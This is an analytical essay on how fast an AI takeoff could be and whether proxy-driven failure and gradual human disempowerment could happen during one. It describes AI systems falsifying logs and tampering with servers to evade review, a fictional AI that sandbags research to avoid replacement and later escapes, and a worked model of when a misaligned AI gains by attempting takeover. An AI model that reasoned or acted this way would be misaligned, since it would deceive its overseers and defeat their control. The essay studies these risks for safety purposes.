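Ten doublings multiply capability by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million. The loop is exploding in the top row and fizzling in the bottom row, but the first thousandfold gain takes only about twice as long in the bottom row. The difference is larger for the second thousandfold gain, which takes about a year in the top row and seven years in the bottom row. So unless r is far from 1, whether there is an "intelligence explosion" affects the first couple of years less than the name suggests.

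The loop's initial speed matters at least as much. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months when they wrote. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running it, so a laboratory that trained a system able to do all its research could run hundreds of thousands of copies, or eventually millions. They guess that this might cut the doubling time to a month or two. But the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. The speed-up would then come later, as the systems needed less computation.

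If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The five doublings would still produce about a thirtyfold gain in under a year. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this to the recent annual improvement of the best AI systems, including the contribution of new hardware, but it would start from systems that could already do AI research. If r were 3, the four doublings after the first would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

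### Estimates of r

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has estimated r for several kinds of software, mostly by comparing gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson report these central estimates:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using training data) | 1.6 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
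| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Four of the five are above 1. Eth and Davidson give the most weight to computer vision, where the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, and they mention a preliminary analysis at Epoch that puts language models at least as high. They conclude that the loop would probably accelerate once AI had automated the research.

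The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. A count of researchers ignores how good they are and how many computers they have. The computer vision figure is also based on the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to run one. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, all with ranges that run from below 1 to above 1. It argues that the measures of both research input and output are too poor to settle the question.

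Even the recent rate of progress is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how much the algorithmic efficiency of language models improves each year. The lowest estimates, which cover only the first stage of training, are 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the scale of frontier models. The highest, which covers the whole process, is ten times a year. Efficiency would double every nine months at the 2.5-fold rate and every three and a half months at the tenfold rate. If research effort grew at the same rate in both cases, the tenfold gain would imply an r about two and a half times as large.

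The value of r may also change. It has to fall as software approaches its physical limits, and nobody knows where those are. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulated the loop, and in the comments on the paper, a co-author called its estimates of the limits especially speculative. He accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation assumed, and that a wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions.

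### Experiments, training runs and other bottlenecks

The example with papers assumes that a researcher needs only time to think. AI researchers also need a great deal of computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments. If a laboratory gets a thousand times as many researchers and no new chips, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing power for experiments.

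How much this slows progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose research output is proportional to the square root of the product of researchers and experiments. A thousandfold increase in researchers alone then raises output about thirtyfold. But if every advance needs a fixed amount of experimental computing, the extra researchers add nothing. Economists have tried to work out which case is closer to the truth by studying how laboratories respond when the relative prices of staff and chips change, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. They suggest that a laboratory could find out by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

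Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments as algorithms improve. That helps if researchers can learn what they need from small models. The reply is much weaker if ideas can't be trusted until they work on the largest models and those models keep growing.

Training also takes calendar time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines what this does to the mathematics. The usual models have the form

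dA/dt = kAᵖ

where A is capability and k and p are constants. In terms of r, p equals 2 − 1/r. If p is greater than 1, A reaches infinity at a definite date. But other equations give growth that outruns every exponential and still has no such date. One is dA/dt = A log A, whose solution is an exponential of an exponential. More practically, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is impossible unless the time needed to go once round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each new generation of AI takes at least a month to build, then however much better it is than the last one, capability is still finite on any given date.

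A minimum doubling time makes the most difference to the extreme forecasts. With an r of 3 and a first doubling of a month, ten doublings take about 80 days. If no doubling can take less than a month, they take ten months. This is not a strict minimum, because a generation might bring several doublings at once. In the slower example at the beginning, where r was 1.11, a one-month minimum doesn't affect the first ten doublings, because they all take longer than that.

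A different worry is that AI may speed up only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system whose running cost is the sum of the costs of two necessary processes. If each accounts for half of the total and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total falls by just under half. Overall efficiency has then not quite doubled, and further work on the cheaper process is almost worthless. Some improvements also have limited room to continue. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can only get twice as fast. In such cases, laboratories would see a growth spurt that might look like the start of an explosion until it stopped.

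AI might also get much better at AI research without getting much better at anything else. It is easy to check whether code runs faster, so an AI system can practise writing faster code. It is far harder to check whether a diplomatic strategy or a new kind of school was a good idea. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output, and only the narrow ones are needed to keep the feedback loop going. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, similarly rejects the inference that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI research is automated. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, so this is the proxy problem occurring within the feedback loop.

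This is a good objection to the idea that faster AI research automatically means faster progress everywhere. It is less reassuring about danger, because programming and finding software flaws are also easy to check, and a system that was superhuman at those alone could do a great deal of harm. Cunningham and colleagues also allow that progress in the narrow tasks could eventually spread to other tasks.

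If the software loop stalls, slower loops could still continue. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes a loop in which AI also designs better chips, and a "full-stack" loop in which it also helps build more of them. More capable AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power. This can happen inside one company long before it shows up in national statistics. But factories and power stations take years to build, so these loops would probably start more gradually. They make a permanent halt less likely, but they don't make a one-year takeoff much more likely.

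### What the measurements show so far

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives the following figures in *Automating AI Research* (2026).

| Year | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
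| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

The horizon grew eighteenfold from o1 to Opus 4.6, a little over four doublings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the recent doubling time at about four months. Clark mentions that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought a horizon of around 100 hours by the end of 2026 was not unreasonable.

It would now be hard to tell whether she was right. METR measured Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, at "at least 16 hours", and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. With few long tasks, passing or failing two or three of them can move the estimate by many hours. So the measure became hard to interpret at about the point where it would have been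 most useful for detecting an acceleration.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one score. Benjamin Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch believes a faster trend began in early 2024, and that outside estimates put Mythos on that trend. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos seems to represent about six months of progress in two months. Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of the difference. His best guess is that Anthropic's version includes more programming and agentic tasks (those in which a model takes many steps by itself), while gains in advanced mathematics affect Epoch's more. If he is right, this could be an early example of narrow capabilities improving faster than others. It could also be a quirk of benchmarks that outsiders can't inspect.

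Most evidence on AI's contribution to research comes from the companies that sell it. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the document that accompanied Mythos, staff estimated a roughly fourfold gain in productivity, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

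These numbers can be consistent, because writing code is only part of a researcher's job. If she spends half her time on it and AI makes that half eight times faster, a day's work takes a little over half a day, and her output rises by about 80 per cent. The real figure may be lower, because more lines of code don't always mean more finished work, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

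Results are also mixed when AI works alone. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in documents published with Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for a well-defined optimisation problem but fail most complex debugging problems. Anthropic says that AI cannot yet design and build its own successor without people, and that this outcome is not inevitable.

Cunningham and colleagues put these pieces together in the most careful attempt so far to estimate whether the loop can sustain itself. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the supply of human researchers and computing power stopped growing. Their condition is

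r × s × 6.5 > 1

where s is the proportional gain in research productivity from one extra point on Epoch's index. The 6.5 is the number of points that a laboratory gains by making its algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient. They find that s has to be at least 15 per cent, which corresponds to an r of about 1. From engineers' reports, they estimate that it has been around 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents. The loop is therefore at about 60 per cent of the strength it needs, and it appears to be getting stronger.

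This is consistent with Eth and Davidson, who asked what happens once AI does all of the research. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the workforce, s × 6.5 reaches 1, and only r matters, provided that experiments are not a bottleneck. People still do much of the work now, so a better model adds less.

The 15 per cent threshold is also very sensitive to r. It drops to 11 per cent with the central estimate for computer vision, 1.4, and to about 6 per cent with the upper estimate, 2.4, in which case the loop would already have passed it. In a note for METR, two of the nine economists behind the calculation call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming. Their work therefore doesn't show that a fast takeoff isn't coming.

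### How long could a takeoff last?

Forecasts of when the loop will close are different from forecasts of how fast it will run afterwards. Clark gives about a 30 per cent chance that by the end of 2027 an AI system will build its successor with no human involvement, and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. Even if he is right, the takeoff could be slow if r is low. The loop might also not close until the 2040s, and the takeoff could then take only a year.

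Davidson forecast that it would take three years to go from automating 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. His 80 per cent interval ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years, according to a summary in *The AI explosion might never happen*, whose sceptical author expects a slower takeoff. Most of the period Davidson forecasts comes before AI can do research as well as people can, so it can't be used directly as the length of a takeoff as defined here.

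The next table uses the numbers above to give a rough range for the later period. It assumes that AI systems have just automated all AI research, and that ten doublings of software capability take them far beyond human level. It uses the low, central and high estimates of r for computer vision. The first doubling takes one month if Eth and Davidson's faster guess is right, and six months if automation brings no immediate speed-up.

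| First doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1.4 | r = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 years | 5 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | 6 years | 14 months | 9 months |
| 6 months | 12 years | 2.4 years | 18 months |

The choice of ten doublings is arbitrary. A thousand times as many copies of a competent researcher may not amount to a superintelligence, so more doublings might be necessary. But the table leaves out new chips, and it only counts progress from running more workers, when a laboratory could also make each one smarter. Governments could slow the process down. Eth and Davidson imagine people tightening the rules when progress seems too fast and relaxing them when it seems too slow, which might hold growth near a steady exponential.

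The evidence therefore leaves open anything from a few months to more than a decade. A takeoff lasting between several months and two years requires only ordinary assumptions, namely full automation of AI research and an r somewhat above 1, or a little below 1 if the process starts quickly. A decade-long takeoff requires either a low r and a slow start, or a serious shortage of computing power for experiments. A takeoff within hours or days, the kind Bostrom called fast, has much less support because it would require laboratories or their AI systems to design, train and test each new generation almost instantly.

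## Can proxy-driven failure happen in a fast takeoff?

The first part of Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like* is set in a world that already uses AI widely, and he noted there that faster progress makes such a world less likely. In a fast enough takeoff, he expected something closer to the stereotype he was writing against, in which a powerful AI takes its makers by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He still thought the basic problems would be much the same, though they would occur inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world, and he expected faster progress to make them worse.

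### How long did Christiano think it would take?

*What failure looks like* calls its first part a "slow-rolling catastrophe", but in the comments Christiano gave a much shorter timescale than the decades readers had imagined. Carl Shulman had complained that the wording made people think no robot army ever seizes control in these scenarios, and he cited a Vox article with this interpretation. Christiano agreed that the first part was misleading about time. He said it covers the last moments in which people could still have prevented the outcome, and that an onlooker might find that period quite brief. He wasn't sure anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049 if there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) in 2050. He expected a robot takeover to follow in something on the order of a year, depending mostly on how early alignment went wrong.

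Christiano concentrated on the earlier period because, he argued, it is far too late to act by the time robots are killing everyone. He also argued that a story about killer robots makes the problem look easier than it is, because readers conclude that developers only need to stop AI from killing people. He thought developers could probably do this for a while, for example by training systems to bring about events that people would rate as acceptable on video, but the videos could still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. In a reply to another commenter, Wei Dai, he listed fast takeoff alongside war and inattention as factors that add to the danger without changing its broad outline.

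Shulman doubted that humanity could stay only partly in control for long. He argued that if people have fairly well aligned AI, they will immediately use it to make better aligned AI and to undo harms such as news feeds that maximise clicks. If they have already lost the power to undo such harms, he thought, they will go on to lose nearly all control over the future. He could imagine a lasting mixture only if it were geographical, with AI systems taking over the United States and China, for example, while Japan's AI systems stayed under human control.

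The commenter SoerenMind found a weakness in the hopeful part of this argument. Systems that are only somewhat aligned may aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to solve alignment. People could still use the systems' work if they could check it, but then supervising the systems would have been fairly easy anyway.

If Shulman is right, the Get What You Measure account fits into a fast takeoff more easily, because it no longer needs a long decline, only a period in which people don't realise they are losing the ability to turn back. But the account also becomes less distinctive, because that period ends in the near-total loss of control that its critics already predicted.

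Christiano later told Ngo that the slow decline might end abruptly, when people finally try to replace the systems and fail, unless society is too disorganised to put up a fight. He thought such disorganisation was fairly likely if there is a catastrophe at all, and perhaps the most likely way to fail. People might then sit still while an AI economy they cannot understand grows explosively around them, and everything might look fine to them because they could no longer find out what was happening.

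### A race between optimisation and correction

Whether proxies fail in a short takeoff depends on both how quickly systems optimise them and how quickly people correct them. The overoptimisation formula can be used to roughly compare the two speeds. With the same made-up values as before, true reward peaks when d, the distance that optimisation has moved a system from its starting point, reaches 2, and the whole gain is lost when d reaches 4. Suppose people review the system at regular intervals, and each review replaces the proxy with a new one and resets d to zero.

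| Rise in d per month | Months between reviews | d at the review | True reward at the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 12 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | −24 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

In the top row, the annual review comes well before true reward peaks. In the next row, the system optimises twelve times faster but review is still annual. True reward peaks after two months, the gain is gone after four, and the review comes eight months later. The −24 is far outside the range the experiments tested, so it means only that the result is very bad. In the bottom row, optimisation and review are both twelve times faster, and the outcome is the same as in the top row.

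Calendar time cancels out, so the outcome depends on the ratio of the two speeds. A fast takeoff is therefore dangerous in this way only if it speeds up optimisation more than it speeds up correction. Nobody has measured d for a ministry or a market, so the numbers only illustrate the argument.

There are three reasons to expect correction to fall behind. One is that optimisation may keep accelerating during the takeoff. If d rises by 1 in the first month, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and 8 in the fourth, monthly reviews find a true reward of 0.75, then 1, then 0, then −8. A review schedule that works at the start fails by the fourth month, and the people who set it would have seen the true reward improve until the second review.

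AI also can't speed up some parts of a review. Suppose an annual review takes eleven months of reading and analysis, then one month of waiting to see how a change affects real customers. If AI does the reading and analysis a hundred times faster, the review takes about 1.1 months, so it is about eleven times faster. If AI also makes optimisation a hundred times faster, d passes 9 before the reviewers finish.

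Finally, the table assumes that a review always works. In the last step of Christiano's argument, the systems come to oppose reform, so suppose that a system can block any review once d has passed 3. People then lose control if a review is more than two years late in the slow case (top row) or two months late in the fast case (bottom row). After a shorter delay, they can still repair the damage. A fast takeoff therefore leaves much less room for ordinary delays such as an illness, an election or a dispute about who is responsible.

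A fast takeoff can't always speed up optimisation. A system can test a million advertisements against a model of the customer in an afternoon, but a school that wants to raise its pupils' exam marks has to wait for the exams. Proxies should fail soonest where a computer can work out the score at once but the real consequences appear much later, as in persuasion, financial advice and AI safety research. Proxies should hold up better where people can check the real result almost as quickly as the score, as with a formal proof.

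### Can AI speed up the reviews too?

The obvious remedy is to let AI systems do the reviewing. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano (2023) expected this in good futures as well as bad ones, because once AI systems make decisions quickly in fields that few people understand, other AI systems will have to detect and correct most of their misbehaviour. He had no objection in principle to good AI keeping bad AI in check, but he pointed out that everybody would then be trusting the AI reviewers.

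He also described how speed makes proxies more important. If developers have time to understand how a system reaches its decisions, they can judge its reasoning. The less time they have, the more they have to follow its advice, see what happens and reward the results they like. A fast takeoff therefore pushes people towards the kind of training that leads to failure in the Get What You Measure account.

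The AI reviewers are also subject to this pressure, because somebody has to decide which ones are good enough to use. A laboratory might plant known faults in a system and keep the reviewer that finds the most. Suppose the real system has 100 serious faults, and 60 of them are of kinds that the staff know how to plant. A reviewer that finds 95 per cent of planted faults will probably find about 57 of those 60. It may find none of the other 40, and its score would still be 95 per cent. Training the reviewer harder on the same test would raise its score without necessarily helping it find the faults that nobody thought of.

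In his talk, Christiano described increasingly serious ways for a system to get a good score dishonestly. It could flatter the people who judge it, write code that passes their tests for the wrong reasons, falsify the logs they use to investigate, or tamper with a server so that they can't investigate at all. In the most serious case, AI systems could together disempower humanity so that no one could later lower their scores. He didn't expect systems to move steadily from one to the next, because people would notice many of the smaller offences and punish them. He didn't know whether punishment would teach systems to behave well or only to avoid getting caught.

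The agents in the Hugging Face incident got as far as falsifying logs. The investigators afterwards relied on AI to read most of the records, and they caught the AI making mistakes. So in 2026 automated review was already fast enough to be useful, but people still had to check it by hand, and those checks don't speed up.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, was more hopeful in his comment on the 2019 post. He somewhat expected the problems in the first part to be solved by default, because people could use AI to improve their own reasoning as the systems got better. He thought the story assumes that human reasoning stays as weak as it is today. SoerenMind described how this might continue if people can build one system somewhat smarter than they are and somewhat aligned. They could use it to build and check the next one, and so on. SoerenMind called this a big assumption, since alignment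 has to improve along with intelligence at every step.

Shah's hope is most plausible if checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. If good alignment research is like that, more AI workers will speed up correction about as much as they speed up optimisation. But if a bad answer can sound as sensible as a good one for years, as with advice on raising a child, the extra workers will mostly produce more answers that are hard to judge. Formal proofs and working code are fairly easy to check, but claims about what a system would do in an untested situation probably aren't.

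### The same failure inside one laboratory

Christiano didn't describe in detail how the first part of his post would play out inside a laboratory, but his argument applies there fairly easily. Suppose a company runs a hundred thousand copies of an AI researcher and tracks its safety by the number of confirmed faults still open. The copies can lower that number by fixing faults. But just as reported crime can fall without a fall in actual crime, they can also lower it by closing reports too early or describing faults so vaguely that no one ever confirms them.

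In the wider economy, organisations with measurable aims take years to win resources from the others. Inside the company this might take a week, because managers can move chips from a project with no measurable results to one whose results are improving. The managers fix their measures whenever they notice one being gamed. After a few months the measures are too complicated for them, so they ask the AI researchers to design better ones. If somebody then proposes stopping all experiments for a month, the systems whose scores depend on those experiments will argue persuasively against it. In this scenario, every step of the original argument happens in less than a year.

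However, AI systems could escape human control in a laboratory without disempowering humanity. In Christiano's original version, AI systems already run factories, courts and police forces by the time people lose control, so they don't have to seize anything. If the takeoff happens before AI has spread that far, the systems in the laboratory control little besides computers. To disempower humanity, they would have to take over the rest of the world, or people outside the laboratory would have to hand it to them afterwards.

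The handover is quite plausible. A company that suddenly has vastly superhuman advisers will find customers in every government, and ministers may soon choose those advisers over their own officials. Humans would then lose control gradually even though the takeoff was fast. The advisers would have learned their goals from the laboratory's proxies during a few hurried months, and outsiders would have had no part in correcting those goals.

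### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of such a handover. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people can steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. The less visible but more important reason, in its view, is that these institutions have always needed people to function. If machines can do the work better and more cheaply, that need disappears.

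Wages make up about 60 per cent of the American economy and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so companies depend on people both to make things and to buy them. As in Critch's production web, competition will push firms to hand more and more decisions to AI. People and firms will also stop investing in skills that machines seem likely to take over, which will speed up the change. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people might keep or even increase their wealth for some time while their share of economic power shrinks. For example, if AI adds 900 to an economy with output of 100, and wages stay at 60, nobody is poorer, but wages fall from 60 per cent of the economy to 6.

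Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as evolving. Ideas, songs and customs spread by being copied, and so far only people have been able to copy them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas by themselves, an ideology could flourish without doing people any good. A small early example they give is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about it entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

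Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which is funded by oil revenue and so can take less notice of its citizens. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order or let a government fall, but a force of machines might do neither. Laws could become so complicated that people need an AI system to tell them what the law is.

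Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the economy, culture or the state to restrain the others can just move the problem from one to another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Companies can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

This argument overlaps with the Get What You Measure account, since AI systems would pursue profit and other existing incentives more effectively than people do. But Christiano was describing what happens if alignment fails, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if each AI system did what its own users asked. They add that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing that loss.

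### How much of this needs slow change?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even "incremental" AI development, as their paper's subtitle calls it, would be enough to cause proxy-driven failure. This doesn't imply that fast progress would be safe. But some of the mechanisms they describe depend on calendar time more than others.

| | What AI could speed up | What would still take calendar time |
|---|---|---|
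| Economy | Decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers | Building robots, factories and power stations |
| Culture | Writing and testing stories, arguments and artificial companions | Getting people's attention; learning from bad experiences |
| State | Drafting laws, analysing intelligence, surveillance | Elections, court cases, equipping an army |

The economic mechanism is probably the slowest, because companies stop needing people only once machines can do physical work too. A software-based takeoff might produce excellent AI managers within a year, while the world still had far too few robots to unload its ships, so dockworkers could still strike. Even if AI made most of the decisions, institutions would have some reason to keep people fed and fairly content while they still did most of the physical work.

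Warnings might also come late. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages look good for most of that period. They rise at first, because machines make the remaining human work more valuable, and then collapse before automation is complete. If the period were two years instead of thirty, wages might start falling only a few months before automation is complete.

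Culture is the clearest case where speed makes proxy-driven failure worse. Societies have gradually learned to cope with spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction, and Kulveit and colleagues call the resulting habits of caution "antibodies". AI could produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to recognise them, so optimisation would again outpace correction, which in this case depends on the public. A person can read only so many messages a day, which limits the damage somewhat, but an AI system can select those messages from millions.

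Reliance on AI advice may likewise depend more on how often people consult it than on how much time passes. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) turns the core of Kulveit and colleagues' argument into a mathematical model of how a person's reliance on an AI adviser changes over time. For a simpler illustration with invented figures, suppose a manager starts by checking everything, and each good piece of advice makes her 1 per cent less likely to check the next. After 300 good pieces, she has only about a 5 per cent chance of checking the next one. Reaching that point takes nearly six years at one piece a week, but three working weeks at twenty a day.

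The early stages could involve people working with AI assistants rather than AI systems acting alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If such teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while a person is still nominally in charge. According to the study, deferring to an assistant isn't a problem in itself. In a fast takeoff, this stage might end before anyone decided which kinds of deference were harmful.

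### Would people let it happen?

The weakest point of gradual scenarios may be how they depict society. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that they treat technology as the driving force and people as bystanders. He says the feedback in these scenarios always makes matters worse, although in real life people also organise, protest and change course. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious conflict.

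This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss regulation, protest and cultural resistance and give reasons why each might fail. But those reasons don't justify expecting each to fail every time. Jedlička is right that their argument would be stronger if they explained why unions, churches and voters with a lot at stake would all lose at about the same time.

Speed matters to this objection because political movements usually take years to grow, so a one-year takeoff could be over before there was an organised opposition. But people also react to what they expect. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI, before the technology arrives. If he is right, resistance could begin well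 before the takeoff, which would give people more time to make corrections.

The head start might not help, though. One of Jedlička's historical examples is the Manhattan Project, after which governments spent more on research with military uses. He also notes that the American government now regards leadership in AI as a military matter, and that China is investing heavily, partly for military purposes. A public frightened of AI might demand either a ban or that its own country develop the technology first.

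Another objection is that dependence on AI is not the same as disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that growing reliance on AI need not end in permanent disempowerment if people still have a realistic way to regain their influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need their claim that the loss of influence becomes effectively irreversible, which is harder to support than the claim that people will rely heavily on AI.

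Christiano's and Shulman's replies to Critch also apply here, since honest AI advisers would warn users who were about to lose their influence permanently. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that a warning doesn't remove the competition, since a firm that heeds it may still lose to one that doesn't. But this answer is more convincing for a single firm than for a government, which can make rules for all the firms in its territory. If the advisers aren't honest, much of the damage comes from ordinary misalignment.

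In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the paper and accepts that gradual disempowerment is a major problem, even in worlds that survive every other danger. But he thinks things could go wrong earlier, faster and more dramatically, especially if people fail to align superintelligence at the first attempt. On this view, the paper's argument still holds, but a fast takeoff may end in catastrophe before gradual disempowerment can happen.

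### A competitive failure that takes months

Critch's post on multipolar failure describes the flash economy, a faster version of his production web. In this scenario, several AI systems become extremely capable within months. They divide up territory to avoid fighting, and each then expands production in its own industry until people can no longer get what they need to live. The outcome is the same as in the production web, but without the years in which firms replace their managers one at a time.

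The flash economy shows that competitive failure can be fast, but it depends on several systems staying roughly equal, which is harder when progress is fast. A developer three months behind the leader has 84 per cent of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but only an eighth if it doubles every month. Theft, publication or deliberate sharing of the leading methods could close the gap, but otherwise one system may win.

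Christiano's question about why the systems in the production web would value production for its own sake is also still a good one. In a slow economy, competition between firms could conceivably select for that goal over many rounds. A few months allow hardly any rounds, so the goal would have to come from training. In that case, the failure in the flash economy would come mainly from proxies used in a few laboratories, and competition would determine how many systems share the resulting goal.

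### Does AI have to spread first, and can anyone slow down?

In his 2023 talk, Christiano described a world in which, before anything goes badly wrong, AI systems already run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. He thought that if every deep learning system had turned against people at the time of the talk, people would probably have been all right, because they didn't yet depend on such systems for much.

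Broad deployment could take longer than a fast takeoff allows. An industry with annual revenue of 100 billion dollars that doubles every year needs more than three years to reach a trillion, which is only about 1 per cent of the world economy. If laboratories automated AI research during those three years, the takeoff would begin while people still ran nearly everything.

AI use can spread much faster inside an AI company, as the rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's code shows. This case is unusually favourable because the staff are enthusiasts, the product was already on their computers and tests can check much of the work. Adoption would take longer in a hospital or a court. But Anthropic's case supports Christiano's remark that in a fast takeoff the problem would occur within a laboratory, because people there already rely on AI for much of their daily work.

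The other assumption, which Christiano shares with Kulveit and colleagues, is that competition keeps everyone from stopping, because those who stop will fall behind their rivals. A fast takeoff makes this pressure stronger. Suppose the laboratory where d rises by 1 a month runs for two months, stops for a month to review its work thoroughly, and repeats this cycle. It works for eight months of the year. If its capability doubles with every month of work, an otherwise identical rival that never stops finishes the year sixteen times as capable.

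That rival has also gone a year without a review, so its systems may no longer be doing what it wants. In such a race, the winner may have built something it doesn't control, and both sides would do better by stopping together. They might still fail to agree, because each has to be able to tell that the other has stopped, and a month leaves very little time to check.

The leader has more freedom to slow down. A laboratory that is six months ahead can stop for three months and still be three months ahead, which is an eightfold advantage if capability doubles monthly. Three months of review may also accomplish more during a takeoff than before it, because AI systems can help. So the claim that no developer can slow down without falling behind is too strong as a general rule. It is most convincing when several developers are within a few weeks of each other and none of them can see what the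 others are doing.

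## Does convergence on power-seeking make disempowerment sudden?

People who accept the convergence thesis often draw two conclusions from it that need separate arguments. They expect power-seeking systems to speed up AI progress, and they expect such systems to make humans lose control more suddenly, whatever the speed of progress.

The speed of AI research depends on how many AI workers there are, how good they are and how hard the remaining problems are, and none of these depends much on the workers' goals. A power-seeking system would have a reason to speed up this research by improving itself, since intelligence helps with almost any goal. But AI companies want better AI anyway, and they would put an obedient system to work on it too. A power-seeking system might even hold progress back, since the next model could replace it.

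AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a system called Agent-4 that does most of the research at a fictional company, OpenBrain, and secretly has different goals from its makers. It deliberately does poor work on research that would lead to its replacement, while looking for a way to build a successor that serves its own goals. The takeoff is very fast because 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at about fifty times human speed, and loyal copies could think just as fast.

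In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, power-seeking slows progress. Agent-4 escapes and gains influence over the armed forces of several countries. The crisis ends in a treaty under which governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power for several months. We can't tell from stories which effect would be larger in reality, but they give little reason to think that power-seeking speeds up a takeoff in general.

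The case for a sudden loss of control is stronger, because a system that plans ahead has a reason to behave well until it can take over.

### When does waiting stop paying?

Suppose a system would have a 30 per cent chance of taking control if it tried today and a 60 per cent chance if it tried in a year, but its developers may replace it before then. A failed attempt leaves it with nothing, and for now we can ignore anything it gains by cooperating. If the chance of replacement is 40 per cent, waiting gives it a 36 per cent chance of success (0.6 × 0.6), so it waits. If the chance of replacement is 60 per cent, waiting gives it only a 24 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.6), so it acts now.

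In symbols, the system waits as long as

(1 − q)p₁ > p₀

where p₀ is its chance of success now, p₁ its chance later and q the chance that somebody replaces it in between. With these figures, it switches from waiting to acting when q reaches 50 per cent.

Fast progress raises later systems' chances of success, which is a reason to wait, but it also makes each system obsolete sooner, which is a reason to hurry. The next table separates these two effects. In the table, a system starts with no chance of success, its chance rises by a fixed amount each week, and it faces a fixed risk of being replaced each week.

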